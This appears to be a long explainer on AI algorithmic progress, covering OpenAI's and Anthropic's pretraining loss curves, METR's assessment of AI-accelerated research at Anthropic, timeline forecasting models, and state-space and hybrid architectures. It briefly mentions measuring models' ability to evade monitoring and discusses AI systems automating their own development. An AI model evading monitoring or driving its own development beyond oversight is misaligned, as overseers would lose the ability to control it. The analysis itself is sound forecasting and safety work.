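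OpenAI's own statements suggest that methods did improve. According to gw, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, likewise presents that model as the product of years of research and big bets in pretraining and other areas. These statements are promotional, but they suggest that the chart may show when OpenAI used its discoveries rather than when it made them, so its researchers could have worked at a steady pace throughout. To measure the contribution of methods, OpenAI could train models with its old and new recipes on the same data at several small compute budgets, as the MIT team did with LSTMs and Transformers. Changing only the architecture in some of those runs would show whether a new design mattered.

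Different training data could also lower this loss, because the test consists entirely of code. A model trained on more code, or on code more like its developer's, will predict the developer's codebase better even if it is no better at anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as unglamorous work that still brings gains. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, warn against assuming that perplexity on one kind of text carries over to others, and built a benchmark that reports perplexity separately for many kinds. If OpenAI's loss fell sharply on code but not on novels, medical papers or ordinary web pages, the training mix would be the likely cause.

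The most consequential explanation is that AI systems had begun to speed up AI research, but this fits poorly with when the break began. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had probably settled the methods for a model released in March 2026 by late 2025. If Brockman is right, some of the research was up to two years old. AI assistance could have contributed more to the later models.

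One company's trend has also changed suddenly before without AI systems doing the research. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that continued into late 2026, points out that growth in OpenAI's capability scores roughly doubled in 2024, when its agents were too weak to be the reason. Anthropic's growth roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got a single boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. This argument is about capability scores, not loss, but it shows that an analyst could easily mistake one company's catching up for a general acceleration.

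The explanations also lead to different predictions. If OpenAI was using up a stock of old ideas and idle compute, the fall should slow once the stock is gone, probably within a year or two. If AI-assisted research was the main cause, the fall should continue or speed up, and other laboratories with similar tools should see it too. The first explanation seems more likely on current evidence, mainly because it fits the dates. But gw offers it only as the default hypothesis until a better one is found, and much of it rests on company statements and outsiders' guesses about training runs.

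### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss curve, which goes back to Claude 1 in 2023. 机器之心 reports that the curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

METR then updated its analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks the difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This supports the view that OpenAI was partly catching up after a slow period of its own. It doesn't explain the smaller acceleration at Anthropic, which may still be due to AI-assisted research.

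Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes to him an upper bound of 10^26 FLOP for most of the Claude models of 2026. This supports his claim, because the bound is under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model, yet some of these Claude models advanced the frontier. More training compute therefore cannot fully explain their lead.

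Kaplan's conclusion seems to contradict Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but their data end in March 2025 and are weak evidence about 2026. Kaplan's statement is also hard to check without compute figures for individual models. "Algorithmic progress" can include better data and reinforcement learning as well as better architectures. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to find and test better methods, even if the final training run is fairly small.

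### Loss as a shared yardstick

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 0.279 is less than a third of GPT-4o's 0.904, although the two models have similar capability scores. Each company tests on its own code, and some code is far more predictable than other code. O'Shei (2026) adds in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that two models with identical capacity can have very different losses if their tokenizers differ.

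According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Even the slopes must be compared with care, because Anthropic's loss can fall only 0.279 below the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and so could not fall by 0.156 a year for two years. An analyst can reasonably compare when each curve became steeper and by what factor, but not the number of points each company gains per year.

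A developer can also change the loss without changing the model much. Kaplan gives this as one of his objections to basing limits on loss, citing both the training set-up and the evaluation format. The format matters because later tokens are easier to predict when the model has seen more of the surrounding text, so a tester who shows the model a whole project will measure a lower loss than one who shows it a single file.

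Whether a company wants a low or high loss depends on how the measure is used. A company that wants to look advanced would want a low loss, and could get one by training on code that resembles the test. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, so a company close to the limit would prefer a high loss. It could stop pretraining early, or leave code out of pretraining and teach it during post-training. Kaplan expects a limit on loss to push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. The step from GPT-4o to o3 showed that post-training can add a great deal of capability with almost no change in loss.

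An independent tester could solve some of these problems by running every company's base models on one private collection of text and reporting the loss per character. The tester would still miss whatever developers had moved into post-training. Kaplan instead proposes combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants Anthropic to share data with OpenAI and others.

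### What outsiders could not see

According to Techkoll's summary of a 5 December research note, METR found no change matching the sudden fall in pretraining loss in two public capability indices, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own. This is surprising if a lower loss makes a model more capable.

In a lightly reviewed note, METR hypothesizes that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length. OpenAI's models could have improved mainly in this respect up to 2025 and mainly in pretraining afterwards, in which case their overall performance would have risen fairly steadily. One test would be to make old and new models answer immediately, without written reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, these scores should show a break in 2026 that the ordinary scores do not. If they show no break either, the doubts about OpenAI's measurement become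 more serious.

Outsiders therefore learned of the change only when OpenAI chose to publish it, nine months after the break. Pachocki writes that the decision took some thought because the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. The same concern keeps most such data private. Naam (2026) complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a report on its research speed. Mowshowitz quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who suspects that the redacted part contained Anthropic's loss figures, though Calvin says he has no private information. Anthropic published its curve 12 days after OpenAI did, so disclosure by one company may make it easier for another to follow.

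Even a forecaster who had OpenAI's losses at the end of 2025 would have underestimated the fall in 2026 by extrapolating from them. The old trend implied a fall of less than 0.02 between February and November 2026, about a seventh of what METR's fit shows. The forecaster might also have concluded that pretraining had nearly stopped improving, a common view in 2025. The trend had been steady for three years, but this was poor evidence that it would continue for a fourth, because it depended on how much one company was investing in pretraining and how well its training runs were going.

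Pachocki expects further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. His forecast deserves more weight than an outsider's because he can see unpublished results, including those of the unreleased model on his chart. But he also leads the research that would have to produce the advances, and laboratories' plans for pretraining have gone wrong before. The published data are consistent with very different outcomes. Over the next year, the loss would fall by about 0.02 at the old rate or 0.16 at the new one. The new rate cannot last long, because it would bring the loss from about 0.78 to zero in five years, and the loss would reach its irreducible level before then.

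## Forecasts that needed a rate of algorithmic progress

OpenAI's loss trend became a poor guide within a year. Forecasters who want to predict when far more capable AI will arrive have had to assume a rate of algorithmic progress over a decade or longer, and a small error in that rate compounds. The best-known example is the "biological anchors" report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She wanted to know when developers could train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

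### Biological anchors

Cotra first estimated how much compute transformative AI would take with the methods of 2020. According to Scott Alexander's summary in the Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors*, Cotra started with the amount of computation a human brain does, then estimated the compute needed to train a network that does as much. Cotra took a weighted average of several such estimates, or anchors, one of which counted the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history.

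She then forecast when a developer could afford that much. Effective compute in a given year is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = spending on the largest run × FLOP per dollar × efficiency of methods

Transformative AI becomes feasible when this product reaches the requirement. Her median date was 2053.

The efficiency term came mainly from a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained six image recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The best one needed 44 times less than AlexNet, which means the compute required halved about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that nobody has trained. She settled on a halving time of about two and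 a half years. She also warned that, of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

In 2026, Alexander revisited the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a comparison John Crox had made with Epoch AI's data. Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, but she had left out the growing length of training runs, and her rate of algorithmic progress was far below Epoch AI's threefold a year. As a result, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Crox put the actual growth at 10.7-fold.

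A simple calculation, which is not a rerun of Cotra's model, illustrates how much the algorithmic rate matters. Suppose that in 2020 the requirement was 10^12 times the effective compute available, roughly the gap Alexander describes, and that physical compute grows 2.8-fold a year (3.6 divided by 1.3). The number of years needed is then 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor in effective compute.

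| Yearly gain from methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (Cotra) | 3.6 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 1.7 (Hernandez and Brown) | 4.7 | 18.0 | 2038 |
| 3 (Epoch AI) | 8.3 | 13.0 | 2033 |
| 10 (Anson Ho's best guess) | 28 | 8.3 | 2028 |

The first date is earlier than 2053 because the illustration holds growth constant, while Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly once training runs became very expensive. Replacing her algorithmic rate with Epoch AI's makes the date almost nine years earlier. Also using Epoch AI's higher figure for physical compute moves it only one more year, to 2032. Crox got a similar answer when he put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, which changed that model's date from 2043 to 2030.

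Alexander concludes that correcting this one parameter would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. He thinks AlexNet's performance was an easy target, where researchers had already found most of the savings, and that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks. Cotra's model had also given dates as early as the present median less than a 10% chance. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had warned about this kind of overconfidence, because the model used single values instead of distributions for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency.

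However, the threefold rate in this verdict is disputed. If Whitfill's correction for differences between laboratories is right, the true rate could be about 12% a year, lower than Cotra's, and the date in the illustration would be 2044. AI did improve faster than Cotra expected, but how much of her error came from algorithms is less certain.

### A contest on mathematics problems

Forecasters who predict benchmark scores also have to assume something about how methods will improve, even if they never state a rate. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest with cash prizes for predicting scores on several benchmarks, which included the MMLU forecast that Chinchilla beat. On MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems, the best score was then about 7%. The forecasters predicted about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva scored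 50.3% at the end of June 2022.

Google built Minerva by further training PaLM, its general language model, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Google reported results for three model sizes, so readers can partly separate the effects of scale and method.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, most common of many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
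| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

PaLM was much larger than GPT-3 but scored 8.8%, slightly below the forecast. Even the smallest Minerva model exceeded the forecast with a single answer per problem. At the largest size, the mathematical training added 25 percentage points, and taking the most common answer added another 17. Scale still mattered, since the smallest model scored only half as much with the same methods. Most of the surprise therefore came from data and methods applied to a model large enough to benefit from them, and none of it required a new architecture.

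Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress too. Epoch AI reviewed predictions about AI progress in 2025 and found a benchmark on which scores were lower than forecasters had expected. It also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores.

### Models with a smooth rate

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast that kept Cotra's structure but estimated the compute requirement from a scaling law instead of from the human brain. In this "Direct Approach", AI becomes transformative when an expert would have to read a very long text, typically at least as long as a scientific paper, to tell the model's writing from a human's.

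The efficiency of methods grows exponentially until it nears a cap:

A(t) = l · (1 − e^(−v/l)), where v = 10^(r·(t − 2022))

Here r is the yearly gain in powers of ten, and l is the largest gain that better methods can ever bring. A is almost equal to v while v is far below l, and the curve flattens as v passes l. To estimate r, Epoch AI started with a study of image recognition that found a 2.5-fold gain a year. It multiplied that rate by a factor for how well such progress carries over to transformative AI, and set the factor by polling its own staff. The result is typically about twofold a year, with a cap above 100,000-fold.

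The median date was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI offered this as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, not as its considered view. The model improves on Cotra's by treating the rate of algorithmic progress as uncertain. But each simulation uses a single randomly drawn rate until the cap starts to limit progress, so the model allows for fast or slow progress but not for a sudden jump.

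### Models with research effort as an input

A smooth trend doesn't explain the rate of progress, so it can't show what would happen if laboratories hired more researchers or ran out of chips. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two earlier attempts to fix this, Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE. Both divide AI research into many tasks and forecast how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. The share of tasks automated and the amount of compute then determine how fast methods improve.

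The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding and then goes on to superintelligence within a single year. Its later forecasting model uses a standard equation from the economics of growth:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · R

S is the efficiency of methods and R is research effort, which combines the number of experiments a company can run with its skill at choosing them. The parameter β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of efficiency, R/S^β. If β is 1, research effort must triple every year for efficiency to keep tripling every year. A one-off doubling of effort would double the growth rate at first, but the rate would then fall back towards its old level, leaving methods about twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been.

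A forecaster can also assume that experiment compute alone drives R. In that case, algorithmic progress slows whenever compute growth slows, and no number of automated researchers can make up for it. Whether AI can speed up its own development in a forecast depends largely on this assumption, so forecasters need evidence for it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their group's scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) corrected their forecasting model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to include the delay between finding a better method and training an AI model with it. This correction made very fast takeoffs less likely in their forecasts.

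### No term for a rare jump

None of these formulas includes a jump of unknown size at an unknown date. Cotra distinguished steady improvement from "breakthrough" progress, which could make an impossible training run feasible, but her halving time describes only the steady kind. In the research-effort models, progress can accelerate sharply, but only because effort has grown.

The omission has a fairly small effect on a forecast of a distant date. In the illustration above, with methods improving threefold a year, a one-off tenfold gain brings the date forward by 13 months, while using the wrong rate for the whole period moved it by almost nine years. A historical average also includes past jumps such as the Transformer. But it is a poor guide to any single year, as reasoning models showed in 2024.

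The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had a different objection to biological anchors. He expected a shift too fundamental for any efficiency factor to describe, just as no amount of money could have bought an aeroplane in 1900. Alexander thinks no such shift had happened by 2026. He considers reasoning models a real break in the trend, but one too small to explain Cotra's error. Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. A model with a fixed rate of algorithmic progress leaves out this possibility.

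### AI systems as researchers

By 2026, AI systems were doing part of the research whose speed forecasters wanted to predict, which added another difficulty. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that no system can yet design and develop its own successor autonomously.

The most detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited the researchers in. METR takes no payment for such work, but the companies give it access to their models. Over 11 weeks, the team examined scores of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

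METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included.

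The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but its spacing is uncertain, which weakens any claim of acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the data from public models alone could also fit a single step up with Claude Mythos and no change in the rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

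### From faster models to faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates what doubling the rate of progress would require. She starts from the fact that capability depends on both training compute and methods. Suppose methods normally account for a share s of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve (1 + s)/s times as fast for the total rate of progress to double. That is three times as fast if s is one half and 2.5 times as fast if s is two thirds, which matches Cotra's range. A normal gain from methods of threefold a year would become 16-fold to 27-fold.

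Researchers must speed up by even more, because they also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

progress in methods = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute follows its previous trend, tripling progress takes nine times the labour. After allowing for uncertainty, she estimates a speed-up of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

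The agreement with staff reports is weak support, because Lifland and colleagues had warned in August that employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's study of coding found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged code at eight times the earlier daily rate. Kwa (2026), also at METR, inferred from this that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good as the old, but some of his colleagues disagree.

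Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's 80% figure. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments too. He uses a formula in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45. If both double, progress doubles, but labour contributes only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. This assumes that Anthropic increased experiment compute in step with labour, which seems likely, though no public data confirm it.

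### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast dates within a week of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029.

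When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date was February 2027. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress gave the second half of 2027, and extending employees' reported speed-up gave mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so they are not fully independent.

The update is also sensitive to METR's central estimate. If the true acceleration is 1.4-fold, the same conversion gives about a 1.3-fold acceleration due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, that is the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, so it would be a much smaller surprise. It seems reasonable to expect faster progress than in early 2025, but the evidence is too limited to predict a date to within a few months.

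### Discovery and large test runs

The same growth equation determines whether the acceleration sustains itself. Suppose AI does all the research and research effort rises in proportion to the efficiency of methods, so R = S. The growth rate becomes S^(1−β), which keeps rising if β is below 1. The published estimates that Epoch AI reviews lie on both sides of this threshold. If experiment compute stays fixed and labour has Tadepalli's exponent of 0.55, the growth rate becomes S^(0.55−β), and β would have to be below 0.55 for it to keep rising. If β is between 0.55 and 1, fixed compute therefore makes growth slow down instead of accelerating.

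The evidence for faster discovery is that models at Anthropic seem to have improved faster without a matching speedup in the growth of training compute. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. AI systems can also choose experiments better and so use less chip time on weak ideas. They are especially well suited to small tests of training data.

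The argument that compute limits algorithmic progress is strongest for large architectural gains like the Transformer's, because an automated researcher may still need large training runs to confirm them. Epoch AI sees this as a reason to doubt that software progress alone could cause an intelligence explosion, but considers the evidence shaky. If moderate-sized runs are enough, AI systems could plan and tune them well.

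On present evidence, AI assistance probably speeds up finding candidate designs and small improvements more than it speeds up confirming them at full scale. A laboratory could then have many more promising designs than it has the compute to test. Forecasters would have to track how much compute laboratories reserve for experiments, which is even harder to find out than the compute used to train a finished model.

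## State-space models, hybrids and other challengers

Researchers have many possible successors to the Transformer, most of which aim to reduce the computing resources that attention needs on long texts. The best tested are state-space models and related designs, which bring back the fixed-size memory of recurrent networks but can be trained in parallel. By 2026 developers had built such layers into models with trillions of parameters, usually alongside some attention layers.

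### Updating a fixed-size memory

A state-space model reads a text token by token and keeps a state h, a list of numbers whose length never changes. For each number x_t in a token's representation, the model computes

h_t = Ā·h_(t−1) + B̄·x_t

y_t = C·h_t

Ā sets how much of the old memory remains, B̄ sets how much of the new input enters, and C turns the memory into an output. Early state-space models used the same values at every step, so they could not store one token and ignore the next. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) illustrates the problem with a copying task in which the tokens to remember are scattered at random among irrelevant ones.

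Mamba calculates B, C and a step size Δ from the current input. It then sets Ā = e^(ΔA), where A is a learned number. If A is −1, the update becomes

h_t = e^(−Δ)·h_(t−1) + (1 − e^(−Δ))·B·x_t

With Δ = 0.01, the memory keeps 99% of its content and the token has almost no effect. With Δ = 3, it keeps 5% and the new input replaces the rest. Training can therefore produce a network that skips filler words and stores names.

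An LSTM's gates do something similar, but they depend on the previous output, so each step has to wait for the one before. Mamba's coefficients depend only on the layer's input, which is available for the whole text at once during training. Each step then multiplies the memory by a known number a and adds a known number b, and two such steps combine into one:

a₂·(a₁·h + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂·a₁)·h + (a₂·b₁ + b₂)

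A chip can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so a text of 1,024 tokens needs about ten rounds instead of 1,024 separate steps. Gu and Dao also wrote code that keeps the state in the chip's fastest memory, which made Mamba up to three times as fast as earlier methods on Nvidia's A100.

### Cost on long texts

A Transformer reads the stored keys and values of every earlier token to generate the next one. This store, the KV cache, grows with the text, so each new token takes slightly more work than the last. A state-space model does the same amount of work for the millionth token as for the tenth.

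*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in which each head of the recurrent layers has a memory of 128 × 128 numbers, or 16,384. An ordinary attention head of the same width stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every token, so its cache reaches that size after 64 tokens and is almost 16,000 times larger after a million. Many Transformers now compress or share their keys and values, which narrows the gap, but the cache still grows.

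Beck and colleagues timed xLSTM, the redesigned LSTM, against Transformers of the same size on a single chip. The two were about equally fast on short prompts, but xLSTM took 30–50% less time to produce its first token on a 16,000-token prompt. After that, the largest xLSTM, with 7 billion parameters, generated each later token faster than the smallest Transformer in the study.

### What a fixed-size memory cannot hold

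A standard recall test gives a model pairs such as A 1, C 3, B 0, M 8, G 5, E 4 and then asks for B and G. The answers are 0 and 5. Attention can find them by comparing the query with every stored key. Linear attention, a close relative of state-space models, instead adds all the pairs into one table S:

S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t·v_tᵀ

and reads the table with o_t = S_tᵀ·q_t. Suppose all keys have length one and the query equals B's key. The output is then B's value plus a share of every other value, weighted by how much its key overlaps with B's. The overlap is zero only for keys at right angles to each other, and there can be at most 128 such keys if each has 128 numbers. Six pairs fit easily. With several thousand, every answer contains traces of many wrong values.

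Forgetting helps when a model can predict which information it will not need, but nothing in a telephone directory indicates which number somebody will ask for later.

Newer designs use the same space better. The delta rule removes whatever the table currently returns for a key before it writes the new value:

S_t = (I − β_t·k_t·k_tᵀ)·S_(t−1) + β_t·k_t·v_tᵀ

With β = 1, the new value fully replaces the old one. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), also gives each channel of the memory its own forgetting rate. Mamba-2 has no delta rule and only shrinks its old memory by an input-dependent factor between 0 and 1, as *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) explains. In Moonshot's tests of two-layer models, KDA was the most accurate at recalling pairs, reversing random strings and tracking 64 separate stacks of items. Mamba-2 failed all three tasks. Even so, Zhang and colleagues call retrieval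 from long texts the main bottleneck for models with only linear attention.

### Why developers mix the two

A hybrid model uses a few attention layers for exact recall and layers that need less computation for the rest. Nvidia researchers made an influential case for this design in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), training models with 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure Mamba models matched the Transformer on many tasks but did worse at copying and at looking up entries in a phone book. A hybrid with attention in only 7% of its layers beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. Nvidia used a similar proportion, about 8%, in its 2025 Nemotron-H models.

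Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, also from 2025, has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Alibaba claimed that the model outperformed the older Qwen3-32B at less than a tenth of the training cost. Most of that saving could have come from mixture of experts, because Qwen3-Next uses about 3 billion parameters for each token and the older model uses 32 billion.

Moonshot tested the proportion by training models with the same compute and settings. *Kimi Linear* reports these results on text unlike most of the training data.

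| KDA layers per attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

A difference of 0.01 is too small to show whether one or three KDA layers per attention layer works better, but the hybrid with three needs fewer computing resources to run. With 15, the hybrid did worse than attention alone.

### Small gains in training, larger savings in use

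Gu and Dao reported that their 3-billion-parameter Mamba model matched Transformers twice its size and that Mamba generated text five times as fast as similar-sized Transformers. If both models were trained on the same amount of text, Mamba needed roughly half the training compute to match the larger model. But the named comparison was with Pythia, an open model family that was not the strongest available baseline. The scaling experiments included a stronger Transformer recipe but stopped at about a billion parameters.

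Beck and colleagues covered a much wider range, with 672 training runs at budgets from 2.8×10^18 to 8.5×10^22 FLOP. xLSTM still had lower loss than the Transformer across the range, but its fitted line was no steeper. At 22 tokens per parameter, the exponents were 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the Transformer. The Transformer's exponent was also slightly higher at the other ratios where the researchers fitted both.

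If those exponents were exact, every tenfold increase in compute would shrink xLSTM's gain by about 14%. A twofold gain at 10^20 FLOP would fall to 1.3-fold at 10^23. The difference between the exponents is small enough to be a fitting error, so it is safer to conclude only that xLSTM's advantage shows no sign of widening with compute, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did.

The study also suggests that xLSTM gains its advantage by using less compute to relate tokens to one another, which allows a larger network within the same compute budget. When loss is plotted against model size, the best xLSTM and Transformer models lie near a single line. The advantage should therefore grow with the length of the training texts, and it did in the experiments, most of which used sequences of 8,192 tokens. xLSTM's own developers ran the study, using a training recipe derived from their earlier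 xLSTM model. They compared it with a Llama 2-style Transformer without mixture of experts or more efficient kinds of attention, and measured loss but not performance on tasks.

Moonshot's comparison was less favourable to its own design. The team carefully tuned five attention-only models, then trained the hybrids with the same settings. The hybrid needed 1.16 times less compute for the same loss. The report's Chinese translation, *Kimi 线性* (2026), gives the fitted lines as

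attention only: L = 2.3092·C^(−0.0536)

hybrid: L = 2.2879·C^(−0.0527)

where one unit of C is 8.64×10^19 FLOP. The hybrid's exponent is again slightly lower, and the two lines meet at about 3×10^24 FLOP. That crossing point is not a forecast, because rounding in the published exponents could move it by a factor of three and the experiments covered less than a tenfold range of compute. But the lines give no reason to expect more than 1.16 at larger scale.

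Moonshot then trained larger versions with 48 billion parameters (3 billion active per token) on 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro against 47.2 for attention only, and averaged 54.5 against 52.2 on tests with long texts. It tied on one mathematics test and was slightly behind on three of the eight long-text scores, although the abstract claims a sizeable margin on every task. Another hybrid, with a simpler recurrent layer, averaged 51.2 on long texts, below attention alone, so the results depend on the kind of recurrent layer as well as the decision to mix.

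| Comparison with a Transformer | Training | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 3 billion parameters | Matches a model twice the size | 5 times the throughput |
| xLSTM, up to 7 billion | Lower loss at all budgets, exponent no steeper | 30–50% less time to first token at 16,000 tokens |
| Kimi Linear, 48 billion | 1.16-fold gain in scaling tests, exponent no steeper | Up to 75% less cache, up to 6.3 times as fast at a million tokens |

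Part of the speedup in the last figure came from Kimi Linear's smaller cache, which let each chip serve more requests at once. With a single request at a time and a million tokens of context, Kimi Linear generated tokens only 2.2 times as fast as the attention-only model. The two models took about the same time to process prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

These savings can still speed up AI progress. During reinforcement learning a model has to write many long answers, so more efficient generation leaves more compute for training. A scaling law for pretraining loss does not include this benefit.

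### Hybrids with trillions of parameters

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes it as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, with 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers. Moonshot acknowledges on its launch page, Kimi (2026), that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models it tested. K3 shows that a hybrid can work at this scale, but not how well a pure Transformer would have done with the same compute.

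The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that K3 converts compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. The figure includes gains from a new way of connecting layers, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training methods, as well as from KDA. Moonshot gives no breakdown on its launch page, but if KDA contributed the 1.16-fold gain from the earlier experiment, it would account for about a sixth of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

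Developers are also making the remaining attention layers more efficient. K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, keeps all 69 KDA layers but replaces the 24 full-attention layers with sparse ones. In the sparse layers, a learned component selects at most 2,048 earlier positions for each position to attend to. Raschka describes a similar mixture in another open model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and sees a general trend in these models towards more efficient inference.

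Switching to recurrent memory makes prompt caching harder. Companies save the KV cache for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when the next request begins the same way. Moonshot reports that this works for over 90% of input in coding. A server can cut off an attention cache at any token, but it can't return a recurrent memory from token 10,000 to its state at token 8,000 unless it saved a copy. Moonshot had to contribute new code to vLLM, a widely used program for running models, to handle this.

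### Diffusion, loops and start-up designs

Text diffusion models generate many tokens at once. In the most common version, the network learns to fill in hidden tokens in a text. To write an answer, the model starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them, keeps the predictions with the highest probability, and repeats the process for the remaining blanks. A 512-token answer might take 64 rounds, compared with 512 steps when generating one token at a time. The network is usually still a Transformer, so diffusion mainly changes how developers train and run it.

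Published evidence suggests that diffusion language models generate text faster than ordinary language models but train less efficiently. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2024) found that diffusion models improved with compute at about the same rate as ordinary models but needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. The start-up Inception Labs claimed in 2025 that its Mercury models generate over 1,000 tokens a second on an H100. Diffusion may become more attractive if training text runs short. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models keep improving over many more passes through the same text than ordinary models do, and eventually overtake them if there is enough compute.

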